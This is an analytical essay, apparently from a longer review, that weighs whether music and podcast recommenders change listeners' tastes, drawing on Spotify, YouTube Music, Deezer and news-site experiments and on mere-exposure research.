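In the spring of 2019, Spotify randomly gave people one of two kinds of podcast recommendations. A few weeks after the experiment ended, it gave everyone the same kind. This is close to the design needed to test whether recommendations have a lasting effect on taste. The experiment did not measure taste in music, but the recommender chose podcasts partly from people's music listening. Holtz and colleagues tracked what users played for two and a half months afterwards.

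### Ten personalised shows or ten popular ones

The experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries. None of them had ever played or followed a podcast on Spotify, though some may have listened to podcasts in other apps. Everyone had a row called "Podcasts to Try" in second place on the app's Home screen. For 405,401 users, the row held ten shows that a neural network predicted they would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. The other 447,536 users saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country. No user's list changed during the two weeks, and the row disappeared as soon as a user played or followed any podcast.

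Spotify randomised "buckets" of about 4,700 users instead of individuals. Users in the same bucket had been through the same earlier experiments, so the researchers based their margins of error on differences between buckets. The two groups were very similar in age, gender and length of membership.

Personalisation increased the share of users who played a podcast during the two weeks, from 4.8 percent in the group shown popular podcasts to about 6.5 percent in the group shown personalised ones. The table shows how the personalised group differed from the popular group, for all podcast streams and then by where in the app the streams began.

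| Measure | All streams | From Home | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who played a podcast | +36.33% | +59.17% | +12.55% |
| Streams per user | +28.90% | +55.75% | +10.47% |
| Category entropy of those who played one | −11.51% | −17.70% | −3.31% |
| Between-user diversity | +5.96% | +14.04% | no detectable change |

Both between-user diversity and the spread of total listening could have increased without any change in people's preferences. The rise in between-user diversity follows almost directly from the lists. Two men of the same age group in the same country would have seen the same ten popular podcasts, but their personalised lists could differ completely. For the same reason, total listening was less concentrated with personalised lists. Across the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts in each group, the Gini coefficient was 0.642 with personalised shows and 0.692 with popular ones.

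### Whether individual listeners narrowed their range

The 11.51 percent fall in entropy comes from comparing only people who played at least one podcast, and the experiment changed who those people were. The fall therefore may not show that personalisation narrowed each person's listening.

If the two groups were the same size, about 136 people would listen to podcasts in the group shown personalised recommendations for every 100 in the group shown popular ones. Suppose that 100 of the 136 would have listened the same way with either list, with an average entropy of 0.62, the popular group's average. Suppose also that the other 36 averaged 0.35, perhaps because most of them tried a single episode. The average for all 136 would then be 0.55, which is what the researchers found in the personalised group. The average would have dropped by 11.5 percent even though nobody's listening had become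 narrower.

Because of this problem, Holtz and colleagues say that the comparison is not causal. To get a causal estimate, they use principal stratification, a method that sorts people by what they would do under each condition. "Always-takers" would play a podcast whichever list they saw, "compliers" would play one only if they saw the personalised list, and "never-takers" would not play one in either case. The method assumes that nobody would play a podcast only if they saw the popular list. Comparing always-takers across the two groups is fair because they are the same kind of people in both.

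Always-takers are hard to identify. Under that assumption, everyone who played a podcast in the popular group is an always-taker, but the listeners in the personalised group are a mixture of always-takers and compliers, who can't be told apart from the logs. The researchers therefore used age, gender and account age to estimate each person's probability of being each type, and weighted the listeners accordingly. They estimated that personalisation lowered the entropy of always-takers' listening by 11.29 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.00 to 12.26).

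That is almost the same as the unadjusted figure, probably because the adjustment relies on weak predictors. Age, gender and account age, together with the experiment itself, explain only about 0.4 percent of the variation in who played a podcast, so the method treats always-takers and compliers in the personalised group as nearly identical. The adjustment also makes little difference to the stream counts. Podcast listeners averaged about 1.52 streams in the personalised group and 1.60 in the popular group, a gap of 0.08, and the method estimates a drop of 0.082 for always-takers.

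The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that always-takers and compliers of the same age, gender and account age listen alike, on average. This is doubtful because compliers, who try a podcast only when the list suits them, are probably less keen on podcasts than always-takers, who would have tried one anyway. The researchers checked that age, gender and account age were balanced within each type, but that check cannot detect a difference in enthusiasm between the types.

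The way Spotify categorised podcasts raises another doubt. It had thirteen categories, and the creators of a show could tag it with as many as they liked. The researchers split each stream equally among a show's tags. A user who played one episode of "World's Best Parents", which had four tags, would therefore have an entropy of 1.39. A user who played one episode of "Trial By Stone: The Dark Crystal Podcast", which had one, would have an entropy of zero. When people play only one or two episodes, the tags can affect the score as much as the listener's choices do. (The averages above are rough, because the published tables are not fully consistent. The shares of users who played a podcast imply about 48,000 listeners, but the entropy comparison includes about 76,000.)

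Holtz and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall in entropy came from shows with fewer tags. They argue that a show with fewer tags is less diverse. That may be true of the show, but one or two episodes are weak evidence of how varied a person's interests are.

Across all users, personalisation raised average entropy by 21.16 percent, reversing the result among listeners. People who play no podcasts have an entropy of zero, and with personalised lists 36 percent more people played one and so could score above zero. Average entropy among those who played something was 11.5 percent lower. Together, these two changes imply a rise of about 20 percent (1.36 × 0.885 ≈ 1.20), close to the measured rise. Unlike the comparison among listeners, this one gives a straightforward causal effect, because it includes everyone Spotify randomised, but that effect mostly reflects more people trying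 a podcast at all.

### Plays that began elsewhere in the app

The result that bears most directly on preferences is the 10.47 percent rise in streams that began outside Home. Only the Home screen differed between the groups, so this rise is a spillover, an effect of the recommendations on listening elsewhere in the app. Holtz and colleagues reason that if people also played different things through search or their library, the recommendations must have changed what they looked for on their own. They conclude that personalised recommendations "have the potential to affect users' preferences".

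A simpler explanation is that listeners returned to shows they had found through the recommendations. Suppose a woman plays an episode of a history podcast from the row on Monday and enjoys it. The row then disappears because she has played a podcast. On Tuesday she wants the next episode, so she searches for the show by name or opens Your Library, where Spotify keeps the podcasts she follows and the episodes she has downloaded. The log records Tuesday's play as starting outside Home, even though the recommendation led to it. She may already have liked history, so neither play shows that the recommendation changed her taste.

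The size of the spillover fits this explanation well. For every 1,000 users, personalisation led about 17 more people to play a podcast from Home and produced about 6 more streams from elsewhere. If one in three of those extra people went back once to a show through search or the library, that would account for the whole increase in streams from elsewhere. Personalised lists also raised follows per user by 51.38 percent, and each follow added a show to the user's library. Some return plays would have started from Home, which has rows for recent listening, but the rest could still easily explain the spillover.

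The 3.31 percent fall in entropy outside Home is weak evidence that preferences changed. Someone who keeps returning to one show will have a narrow listening record whatever else they might enjoy. The figure also compares only people who played something outside Home, so the fall could reflect a change in who those people were. Across all users, entropy outside Home rose by 7.36 percent.

Spotify's logs could help separate the two explanations. If the extra plays were mostly of shows that had appeared in the user's own row, return visits would explain them. If people were searching for other podcasts on similar subjects, the recommendations would have affected their listening more broadly, though perhaps only by making them aware that such podcasts existed. The published results give the number and category of plays outside Home, but not whether the user had already seen the show on Home.

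### After the row disappeared

If recommendations had given people new interests, the two groups should have kept listening differently after the experiment. If people were only returning to shows they had found, the difference should have faded as they finished those shows or lost interest.

Holtz and colleagues compared the groups in half-month periods from 3 May to 17 July. The gaps in streams per user, entropy and between-user diversity all shrank quickly, and in some cases vanished, both on Home and elsewhere in the app. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, they conclude that short exposure to personalised podcast recommendations "does not affect long-term listening behavior", including what people seek out for themselves.

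That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the main text of the same version, where the discussion raises the possibility of changed preferences without mentioning the fade-out. The follow-up appears only in a footnote and the appendix. In a later version, Holtz and colleagues moved the follow-up into the main text and added that a company can "course correct" if recommendations affect listening in ways it does not want. They kept the remark about preferences but now mention the lack of long-term change right after it. The main estimates are the same in both versions, but the later one corrects a table that had shown the entropy difference with the wrong sign.

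Changes to the app make the follow-up harder to interpret. Spotify removed the row after the experiment. In mid-May it began testing how prominently to show podcasts, in late May it brought back the personalised row for all users in a less prominent place, and in early June it boosted podcast rows for everyone. Both groups saw podcasts on Home about equally often throughout, so the changes favoured neither group. But once everyone was getting personalised recommendations, the gap could have closed partly because the popular-list group caught up, and not only because the effect on the personalised group wore off.

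The first half of May gives the cleanest comparison, because neither group had the row. The gaps had already begun to shrink by then. People also saw far fewer podcasts on Home than during the experiment, so they listened to fewer podcasts and any difference between the groups was harder to detect. Someone might have developed a mild interest in history podcasts without looking for one, but a strong new interest should have led to more searching, and no such increase lasted.

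The follow-up is good evidence that this treatment had no large lasting effect on what people played. It is much weaker evidence about recommenders in general, because the treatment was slight. The ten suggestions never changed, and the treatment ended at the first play for anyone who acted on them. The experiment was very unlikely to detect the mere exposure effect, which depends on repeated encounters, or the changes in Knight's model, which concerns tastes that take months or years to develop. The experiment also had no feedback loop, because the researchers fixed the lists in advance.

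The results also may not fully apply to music, because people usually choose a podcast for its subject and hear an episode once, while most music listening is replaying. Everyone in the experiment was new to podcasts on Spotify. A few suggestions might affect them more than they would experienced listeners, since newcomers have no habits to overcome, but newcomers might also lose interest more easily.

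### Experiments in shopping and news

Both groups in the Spotify experiment saw recommendations, so the results compare two ways of recommending and cannot show what would happen without any. Spotify also had long-term holdouts, groups of users it left out of experiments on the Home screen, who never saw the row. These users could have helped answer that question, but the researchers did not include them in the analysis.

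Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, did have a group without recommendations. They studied 1,138,238 visitors to a large retailer's Canadian website over two weeks in August 2013, and most were in this group. Some of the others saw a panel of products that people who viewed an item had also viewed, and the rest saw products that people who bought it had also bought.

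Lee and Hosanagar's results were roughly the opposite of Spotify's. Both kinds of recommendation made total sales more concentrated, while the variety of each person's purchases stayed about the same or rose slightly. With recommendations based on purchases, the share of sales going to the top product subcategory rose from 2.2 to 5.6 percent. Shoppers also combined more kinds of product. The top subcategory shared buyers with 43 others in the group without recommendations, and with 61 in the group with purchase-based recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar explain that people explored more but were led to the same products, because the system recommended what similar shoppers had bought. Niche products sold more but lost market share because sales of popular products grew more.

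Holtz and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. Different measures cannot be the whole explanation, because both studies calculated Gini coefficients for total consumption and these moved in opposite directions.

The comparison groups probably matter at least as much. The Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with a list of hits, which concentrates listening by design, whereas the comparison group on the shopping site found items for themselves. A recommender could easily spread consumption more widely than a list of hits but less widely than unaided browsing. If so, the two results do not conflict, and the Spotify experiment does not show that recommenders make total listening less concentrated than it would be without them.

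An experiment on a German news site used a comparison closer to Spotify's and got a similar result for individuals. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) tested personalising the fourth article from the top of the site's homepage from December 2017 to May 2018. In some visits, a human editor chose the same article for everyone. In others, an algorithm chose from about 80 articles already on the homepage, using the reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking on at the time.

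Each reader's clicks on that position were more concentrated in a few subjects when the algorithm chose. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each subject's share of a reader's clicks and is higher when reading is narrower, was 6 percent higher with the algorithm. The increase was larger for readers who had visited more often and for those whose reading was narrow before the experiment.

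Claussen and colleagues describe this as an algorithm drawing people into a "rabbit hole" by continually reinforcing their preferences. Their experiment lasted ten times as long as Spotify's, so it had a better chance of detecting gradual change, but it does not show that readers' preferences changed. Spotify kept each user in the same group throughout, while the news site randomised every visit separately, so the same reader sometimes got the editor's choice and sometimes the algorithm's. If months of personalised articles had narrowed a reader's interests, that reader would have clicked more narrowly in both kinds of visit, and the comparison would have missed much of the change.

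A better explanation for the pattern is that the algorithm improved as it gathered data on each reader. It drew fewer clicks than the editor when it had data from up to about three earlier visits, but 18.5 percent more after about 50. With more data, it became better at finding articles on the subjects each reader already tended to click on, which would have narrowed their reading even if their interests had not changed.

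## Platform experiments that change what the ranking rewards

In the 2019 podcast experiment, Spotify recommended shows that a neural network predicted people would follow. A follow takes one tap and is weak evidence that someone will still be listening two months later. Spotify has since given its podcast recommender a longer-term target, and YouTube Music has tried several ways to put unfamiliar music on its homepage. Both companies tested their changes on millions of people and measured plays, though some of their measurements come closer to taste than others.

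### Sixty days after a discovery

Spotify's Home screen has a shelf called "Shows you might like", which offers podcasts the user has never played. The company used to rank such recommendations by the chance of a "discovery", meaning that the user plays part of an episode. In 2023, Lucas Maystre and other Spotify researchers described a replacement, which scores each show by

$$P(\text{discovery}\mid\text{impression})\times E(\text{active days}\mid\text{discovery}).$$

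An impression is a recommendation that appears on the user's screen. Active days are the days on which the user plays the show during the 60 days starting with the discovery. Suppose show X has a 10 percent chance of discovery and then gets 2 active days on average, while show Y has a 5 percent chance and gets 8. Ranking by discoveries puts X first, but the newer score puts Y first because Y has 0.4 expected active days and X has 0.2.

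The drawback is that the system could learn only from discoveries at least 60 days old, as Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues explain in *Impatient Bandits* (2025). Until a new show had discoveries that old, the system gave it a default number of active days that had nothing to do with its content. Spotify therefore couldn't tell whether people kept returning to a show while the show was still new.

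Their solution uses the fact that the 60 days go by one at a time. If many people return to a show in the first week, they will probably still be returning in the seventh, and records of older shows reveal how strong that link is. The full model tracks all 60 days, but a version with one early measurement shows how it works. Let $x$ be a show's true average number of active days in the first ten days and $R$ its average over all 60. Past shows supply the typical values $\mu_x$ and $\mu_R$. If the first $n$ listeners to a new show average $\bar{x}$, the prediction is

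$$\hat{R} = \mu_R + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+v/n}\,(\bar{x}-\mu_x),$$

where $v$ is the variance between listeners to the same show. Suppose past shows average 2 active days in the first ten and 6 over the full period, with a covariance of 0.75, a variance of 0.25 between shows and a variance of 2.5 between listeners. A new show averages 3 active days in its first ten. If that average comes from 10 listeners, the model predicts 7.5 active days over the full period. If it comes from 1,000, the model predicts 9.0, because it has less reason to put the good start down to luck.

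Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in simulations built from real listening to 200 podcasts. One rival method used whether people came back the day after discovering a show instead of the 60-day total. That was a poor guide to the total, and the method kept recommending the wrong shows. Another rival waited for the full 60 days and did about as badly until the first results arrived. When the researchers replaced the oldest show with a new one every day, their method lost less than half as much listening as either rival, measured against always picking the best show.

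The live test ran for two months and involved hundreds of millions of users. Spotify randomly gave each user one of two rankings, and both aimed for active days over 60 days. They differed only in whether they used the early signs or waited. The test therefore shows the value of learning the slow target sooner, and does not directly compare a slow target with a fast one. (The title refers to "bandit" problems, in which a program has to try options in order to learn which pay best. The version in the live test did no deliberate trying out.)

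| Change per impression | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | up nearly 30% | slightly down |
| Minutes played over 60 days | up over 50% | up over 10% |
| Days on which users returned | up over 50% | up over 10% |

Both groups saw almost the same number of recommendations, so the gains came from changing which podcasts were shown or who saw them. Across the whole shelf, people tried slightly fewer shows and came back to them more. For new shows, the figures imply at least 15 percent more return days per discovery (1.50 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.15), on top of the increase in discoveries.

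A return visit is better evidence of liking than a first play, because the listener has heard the show and chosen it again. But it only shows that they like that show, and the ranking could have matched it with people who would have liked it all along. Six months after the test, the researchers had enough data to measure how well each new show kept its listeners in general. Their ranking had shifted impressions from the half that kept listeners worst to shows that kept them well. Recommending better shows is enough to explain the result, even if nobody's taste changed.

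The measurements also count minutes of a recommended show only when a user plays it directly from the recommendation, so they leave out what those minutes replaced. Someone who replaces an old history podcast with a recommended one adds to the total, even if they listen no more than before and like history just as much.

### What a longer horizon rewards

A 60-day target penalises podcasts with enticing titles but dull episodes, and rewards those that take a few episodes to enjoy, like genre B in the two-genre example.

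The new target gives the same credit whatever the reason people return. Suppose two podcasts each have a 5 percent chance of discovery and then get 8 active days, so both score 0.4. One is about cycling and attracts people who already cycle. The other is about unsolved murders and, over a month, gets people with no interest in crime to listen every morning. If the murder podcast got 10 active days, it would rank higher. The old target ended with the first play, so it would have given the show no credit for creating an interest in crime. Counting later listening penalises a dull podcast with a good title, but it also rewards podcasts for creating new interests.

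Maystre and his colleagues at Spotify built their approach on the hypothesis that recommendations satisfy users in the long run by helping them form "item-level listening habits", such as a regular routine with one podcast. A system designed to build habits is meant to change what people listen to later. People can form a habit without a change in preference, but a change in what they like would also serve that purpose.

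The design limits the reward for shaping taste, because the score credits a recommendation only with later plays of the same show. If an easy introduction to jazz makes a listener more receptive to twenty other jazz podcasts, plays of those podcasts don't count towards its score. The ranking is therefore not rewarded for leading people step by step towards a taste that would increase their listening. Maystre's team started from a general reinforcement-learning model that could in principle have counted such effects, and simplified it to make it practical. Scoring recommendations by everything a user played over the following year would reward shaping taste more, but it would also be better at identifying music that takes a long time to like. Sixty days is probably too short for the slow-growing tastes in Knight's argument.

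### Making room for unfamiliar music

Another way to change the reward is to give extra credit for variety. Spotify researchers studied this with Hansen (2021), then an intern, who reprinted the work in his doctoral thesis, *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading*. They list helping users to "discover new content or inculcate new tastes" among the benefits of diverse recommendations. Changing taste was thus an explicit hope at Spotify, though the study measured success by whether people skipped tracks.

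In a sample of 2 million recommended tracks, listeners skipped less when a track resembled their past listening, while a track's popularity made no difference. In a million sessions, similarity to past listening did not correlate with session length. The researchers concluded that Spotify could shift listening towards more diverse music without making users less satisfied. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Spotify had already chosen to recommend these tracks, so the unfamiliar ones were probably more likely to appeal to listeners than most unfamiliar music.

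The study also compared four rankers of increasing complexity. The more complex ones predicted better what people would play, but relied more heavily on popular songs and songs close to the user's history. One remedy is to rank songs by a weighted average of predicted satisfaction and diversity. Suppose a familiar song scores 0.80 for satisfaction and 0.10 for diversity, and an unfamiliar one scores 0.60 and 0.70. With a weight of 0.2 on diversity, the familiar song ranks higher, at 0.66 to 0.62. With a weight of 0.3, the unfamiliar song ranks higher, at 0.63 to 0.59. The service has to choose the weight, and it can't determine the right one from skips alone.

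*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a wider range of remedies on YouTube Music's homepage. The homepage used a model that was retrained continuously on the past four weeks of data and tended to recommend music people had already played. Most tests lasted two weeks, with millions of daily visitors in each group. The paper defines new releases as music that came out in the past seven days, and novel music as music the user has never played on the platform. The table shows changes relative to the usual homepage, with a dash where the researchers detected no change.

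| Change to the system | New releases, first day | New releases, first 7 days | Novel music | Artist diversity | Homepage engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the scores of new releases | – | – | – | – | −0.28% |
| Spread items by release date | – | – | – | −1.17% | – |
| Give recent data more weight in training | – | – | +0.91% | −0.27% | – |
| Correct for position on the screen | – | −3.39% | +4.70% | +0.79% | – |
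| Estimate uncertainty without using it | +5.32% | +1.87% | – | – | – |
| Raise the scores of uncertain items | +7.75% | +3.30% | – | −0.95% | – |
| Give uncertain items more weight in training | +4.33% | – | −1.46% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
| Position correction and uncertainty weighting together (one week) | – | −3.41% | +2.92% | +0.90% | −0.43% |

(The researchers' text gives the last increase in novel music as 1.85 percent, which does not match their table.)

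The largest gain in novel music came from correcting for position. People click on items at the top of the screen partly because they are at the top, and on this homepage those items are often old favourites. The engineers added a small side network during training to account for the effect of position and device, then removed it when the model ranked items for listeners. This reduced the advantage of old favourites. It also moved attention away from hits in general. New releases did worse, because those by famous artists had benefited from the same bias.

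The 4.70 percent gain measures a change in what people played, not in their taste. The service showed people more music they had never played, and they played more of it, but they might have done the same earlier if they had been shown it. The measure is also poorly suited to detecting an acquired taste, because a song no longer counts as novel once a listener has played it. Someone who tries a song once adds as much to the measure as someone who comes to love it and plays it for years.

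Rankings that favoured uncertain items produced the largest gains in engagement with new releases. The model estimated how uncertain it was about each item, and the system gave the more uncertain items a higher score or more weight in training. First-day engagement with new releases rose by 5.32 percent even when the model produced these estimates but they were not used. Using them to raise scores increased the gain to 7.75 percent, but the margins of error overlap. Most of the gain may therefore come from a side effect of changing the model, rather than from favouring uncertain items. Ranganathan and colleagues say they cannot fully explain this side effect.

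Giving uncertain items more weight in training reduced homepage engagement by 0.40 percent, the kind of early loss that Knight predicts from exploration, but raising their scores caused no detectable loss. Neither test ran long enough to show the later gain he also predicts. Ranganathan and colleagues say two weeks is short compared with the time discoveries would need to affect whether people stay with the service or how widely they listen.

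### When the recommender adapts

The simplest of the YouTube changes, a higher score for new releases, worked only briefly. Impressions of new releases rose sharply in the first days and returned to normal within a few more, while the boost was still running. Listeners had left many of the extra recommendations unclicked, and other parts of the system then showed those items less; listeners had not tired of new music. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the system's response partly to retraining and partly to rules that demote items people see and ignore. The rules seem the more likely cause of such a quick reversal, since the researchers say they act faster than the model can adapt. The gains from uncertainty estimates lasted better, though with the training method they came mostly from songs on their day of release.

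In other circumstances, a recommender can prolong the effect of a boost after the boost ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to encourage people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made a randomly chosen group of users more likely to see clips in which celebrities urged them to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

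The change outlasted the campaign, which could mean that some viewers acquired a liking for celebrity clips. Luo and colleagues argue instead that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their explanation, the campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender went on offering similar videos. They support this with logs showing that the mix of videos changed after the campaign. But they assume that each viewer's preference already existed. If a viewer's preference had grown during the campaign, the recommender would also have offered that viewer more celebrity videos.

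If a test puts two groups on different recommenders and then moves everyone to the same one, the two groups will still get different recommendations, because the software uses what each person played during the experiment. A listener who heard a lot of jazz in the first phase will get more jazz in the second, and will probably play more of it, even if she likes it no better than before. To rule this out, a service would have to offer both groups the same songs for a while, or base recommendations only on what each person played before the experiment.

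### Asking listeners what they want

All these rankings use what people play as evidence of what they want. Spotify's Taste Profile, which reached Premium subscribers in the United States in September 2026, also lets listeners say in their own words what they want to hear.

Letting listeners state what they want could correct some mistakes that would remain however long a test ran, such as taking a toddler's nursery rhymes for the parent's own taste. Listeners could also express wishes that their behaviour contradicts. Someone who wants to learn to enjoy opera might skip most of it in the first month, and a system that learned from skips would stop offering it. If she could ask the service to keep playing some opera anyway, she would decide for herself whether her present taste or the one she hopes to acquire should count. Otherwise the engineers make that choice for her when they decide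 how long a test runs.

Past recommendations can still influence what listeners ask for, though. If a year of recommendations has given the rock listener a taste for jazz, she will ask for more jazz, and her request will reflect that change as much as her plays do. She will make the same request if the recommendations only taught her that she would enjoy jazz, so the request alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. She also cannot ask for a style she has never heard of, so her requests depend partly on what the service has played her. Requests can also go out of date. A listener who wrote "only rock" in January and forgot about it could be stuck with her January taste, much like the person whose starting preferences the system protects in Carroll's comparison of objectives.

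A service that lets listeners describe what they want in words still has to rank songs. Thousands might fit "something calm for the evening", and a service that chooses among them by how likely the listener is to finish each one still has a reason to prefer songs that keep people listening. Similarly, if a company asks listeners to describe their taste and keeps whichever version of the request leads to the most listening, it may end up drawing out the wishes that suit the company best.

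To test how far recommendations shape such requests, a service could randomly assign people to one of two recommenders for several months, then ask everyone, on the same blank screen, what they would like to hear. If the two groups asked for different things, the recommenders would have influenced their requests, but that alone would not show whether people's taste had changed or they had only learned what music exists.

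## Studies that ask listeners about their taste

One way to learn about people's taste beyond what they played is to ask what they would like to hear. Psychologists have long used another method, in which they choose what people hear and how often, then ask them to rate it. Everyone rates the music under the same conditions, so neither the songs an app offers nor its layout can explain differences in the ratings. But these studies have tens or hundreds of participants instead of millions, and few last more than a month or two.

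### Liking what is familiar

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to improve a person's attitude towards it. By "mere" exposure he meant only that the person could perceive the thing, without any reward or explanation. The paper opens with a 1967 Associated Press report about a student at Oregon State University who had been coming to class for two months inside a big black bag. The professor said the other students had gone from hostility to curiosity and finally to friendship.

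Zajonc drew some of his evidence from language. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning, and in 126 pairs they chose the word that was more common in print. People may write more about things they like, so he also used experiments that varied how often people met nonsense words and symbols. There was little older direct evidence, and its methods were dated, but nearly all of it was about music.

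*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) reports a better test with music. In the first of three experiments, 50 students heard six short piano sequences, two of them 4 times, two 16 times and two 64 times. Thirty students had to count the notes. The other 20 listened for particular words in a story played in one ear while the sequences played quietly in the other. Everyone then rated the six sequences and six new ones from 1 to 7.

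Among the students who followed the story, liking rose with the number of hearings. Among those who counted notes, it hardly changed, with averages between 3.72 and 3.85 regardless of the number of hearings. These sequences were mechanical and fitted no Western scale, while the other experiments used more realistic music. With background listening, liking rose more for more realistic music. With attentive listening, liking for the most realistic music rose and then fell.

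Szpunar and colleagues point out that most everyday listening happens in the background. If their result carries over to streaming, someone who keeps hearing a song while cooking may go on liking it more for longer than an attentive listener would. That is far from certain, because the background listeners heard all 168 presentations and gave their ratings within about ten minutes. Sixty-four hearings spread over a year could have a quite different effect.

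The experiment also measured liking for particular sequences. A listener who comes to like one jazz record after ten plays may not have acquired a taste for jazz. To change what she listens to in general, a service would need the effect to spread to records she hasn't heard.

### The same curve in Deezer's records

Researchers at Deezer have looked for this rise and fall in listening data. They didn't ask anyone about liking, but they could follow far more people hearing real songs. *Discovery Dynamics* covers 124 tracks from seven albums released on the same day in November 2021, and 125,000 users who met at least one of those tracks 40 times within two months. The researchers took playing a song for 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest. They fitted the probability of such a play at the $x$th exposure as

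$$P = \Phi(0.7952 + 0.0048x - 0.0002x^2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The curve peaks at 12 exposures. For 30 classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, the probability only declined.

The rise is tiny. The formula gives about 78.9 percent at the second exposure, 79.5 percent at the twelfth and 75 percent at the fortieth. The researchers say that the formula does not capture the full shape of the data, so the real rise may be steeper. The sample is also mostly fans, since few other people would hear a new song 40 times in two months, and fans had little room to like it more.

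The wider evidence on sounds is mixed. *Discovery Dynamics* describes a meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves from 81 articles, in which liking generally rose and then fell with repeated exposure. The exception was sounds, for which the fitted curve fell and then rose. This is hard to reconcile with the review of music studies that supports Knight's inverted U.

*Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), a second Deezer study, followed tracks released in August 2022 and counted a song as listened to only if the user played more than 80 percent of it. The researchers grouped pairs of users and songs by the user's total number of exposures to the song. In every group, about 62 percent of first exposures counted as listens. Over later exposures, that share rose and then fell for pairs with 17 or more exposures in total, but only fell for pairs with 5 to 16.

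This sorting makes it hard to tell what effect repetition had, because users who took to a song kept playing it and ended up in a higher group than those who lost interest and stopped. The early rise in the high groups may reflect people finding songs that suited them, as well as any effect of hearing the songs again. A service could separate the two by randomly varying how often it played a new song to each person.

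Sguerra and colleagues also built a model of how interest in a song develops. Each user and song start at some distance $D$, which stands for how unfamiliar or complex the song seems to that user. Plays at times $t_j$ reduce the distance, and forgetting restores it:

$$D_t = \max\Big(D - \lambda \sum_{j}(t - t_j + c)^{-\alpha},\; 0\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how much each play counts, $\alpha$ sets how fast its effect fades, and $c$ limits the effect of a very recent play. With $D = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and ignoring $c$, a user who played the song one day ago and four days ago is at a distance of $2 - (1 + 0.5) = 0.5$. After another 99 days without hearing it, the distance is back up to 1.8. Interest is highest at a distance somewhere between those of strange and overfamiliar songs.

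Sguerra and colleagues designed the model to move the user closer to one song and leave everything else where it was, because someone who discovers a new interest needn't lose the old ones. Simpler models shift the user's whole taste towards whatever they last heard, which presupposes that exposure to a song changes taste in general. Tran and colleagues assume, less sweepingly, that familiarity with some songs carries over to similar ones. This helped them predict which new tracks people would play, but people who have heard a lot of jazz mostly chose to hear it, so good predictions don't show that hearing jazz made them like it.

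All these models treat a play as evidence of interest. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) adds an estimate of how uncertain that evidence is at different stages of repetition. The estimate is useful for recommending songs, but it doesn't show why someone played a song.

### A month of electronic music

In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2024), Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo come closest to asking whether recommendations change taste in a genre. They recruited 110 Spotify users aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who did not often listen to electronic music. Participants listened as usual for four weeks. For the next four weeks, they heard and rated a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday. After another four weeks without sessions, they completed a final questionnaire.

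Each mix contained 45-second excerpts from four little-known tracks. One group heard only trance, a danceable style with few acoustic instruments. The other heard a different genre in each of the 20 sessions, from techno to electroacoustic music. Everyone in a group heard the same mixes, so the recommendations were not personalized.

Participants answered the same questionnaire six times. To measure openness, it asked whether they would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. Each yes scored one point. A second measure was an implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Someone who sorts faster when "techno" shares a key with "joy" than with "agony" is taken to have a positive association with the genre. The questionnaire also asked what electronic music sounds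 like and when people would play it.

The table combines the two groups. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Porcaro and colleagues report for the 94 people they analysed. Eight of those people are missing from the final figures.

| | Before the sessions | Four weeks after the last session |
|---|---|---|
| Open to an hour a week or more | 70 of 94 (74%) | 72 of 86 (84%) |
| Positive association | 34 of 94 (36%) | 22 of 86 (26%) |
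| Neutral association | 38 of 94 (40%) | 42 of 86 (49%) |
| Negative association | 22 of 94 (23%) | 22 of 86 (26%) |

The share of people open to the genre rose by nine percentage points, but their number rose only from 70 to 72. If the eight missing people were all less open, their absence alone would have raised the share from 74 to 81 percent. A test that compares people with themselves avoids this problem. It showed a marginally significant rise in openness straight after the sessions (p = 0.10) and a weaker one four weeks later (p = 0.16). The typical score was 4 out of 5 throughout. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that the effect on openness decays quickly once the recommendations stop.

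Fewer people had a positive association with electronic music at the end, but as many had a negative one as at the start. This supports only half of the researchers' interpretation, that listeners shed both positive and negative attachments to the genre. The test is also unstable, since the same person's scores at different times have a correlation of only about 0.3. With a measure this noisy, people with extreme scores tend to score nearer the middle next time, whatever they have been listening to. The safest conclusion is that a month of sessions did not make people's associations with the genre more pleasant.

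Variety made no detectable difference to openness or associations, but it did make people more curious. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, though they weren't paid to. A median of 15 people did so in the varied group, compared with 9 in the trance group. Participants opened the playlist even after some sessions that most of them disliked, and the varied group gave slightly lower ratings overall, so a service would have been wrong to treat these visits as a sign of liking.

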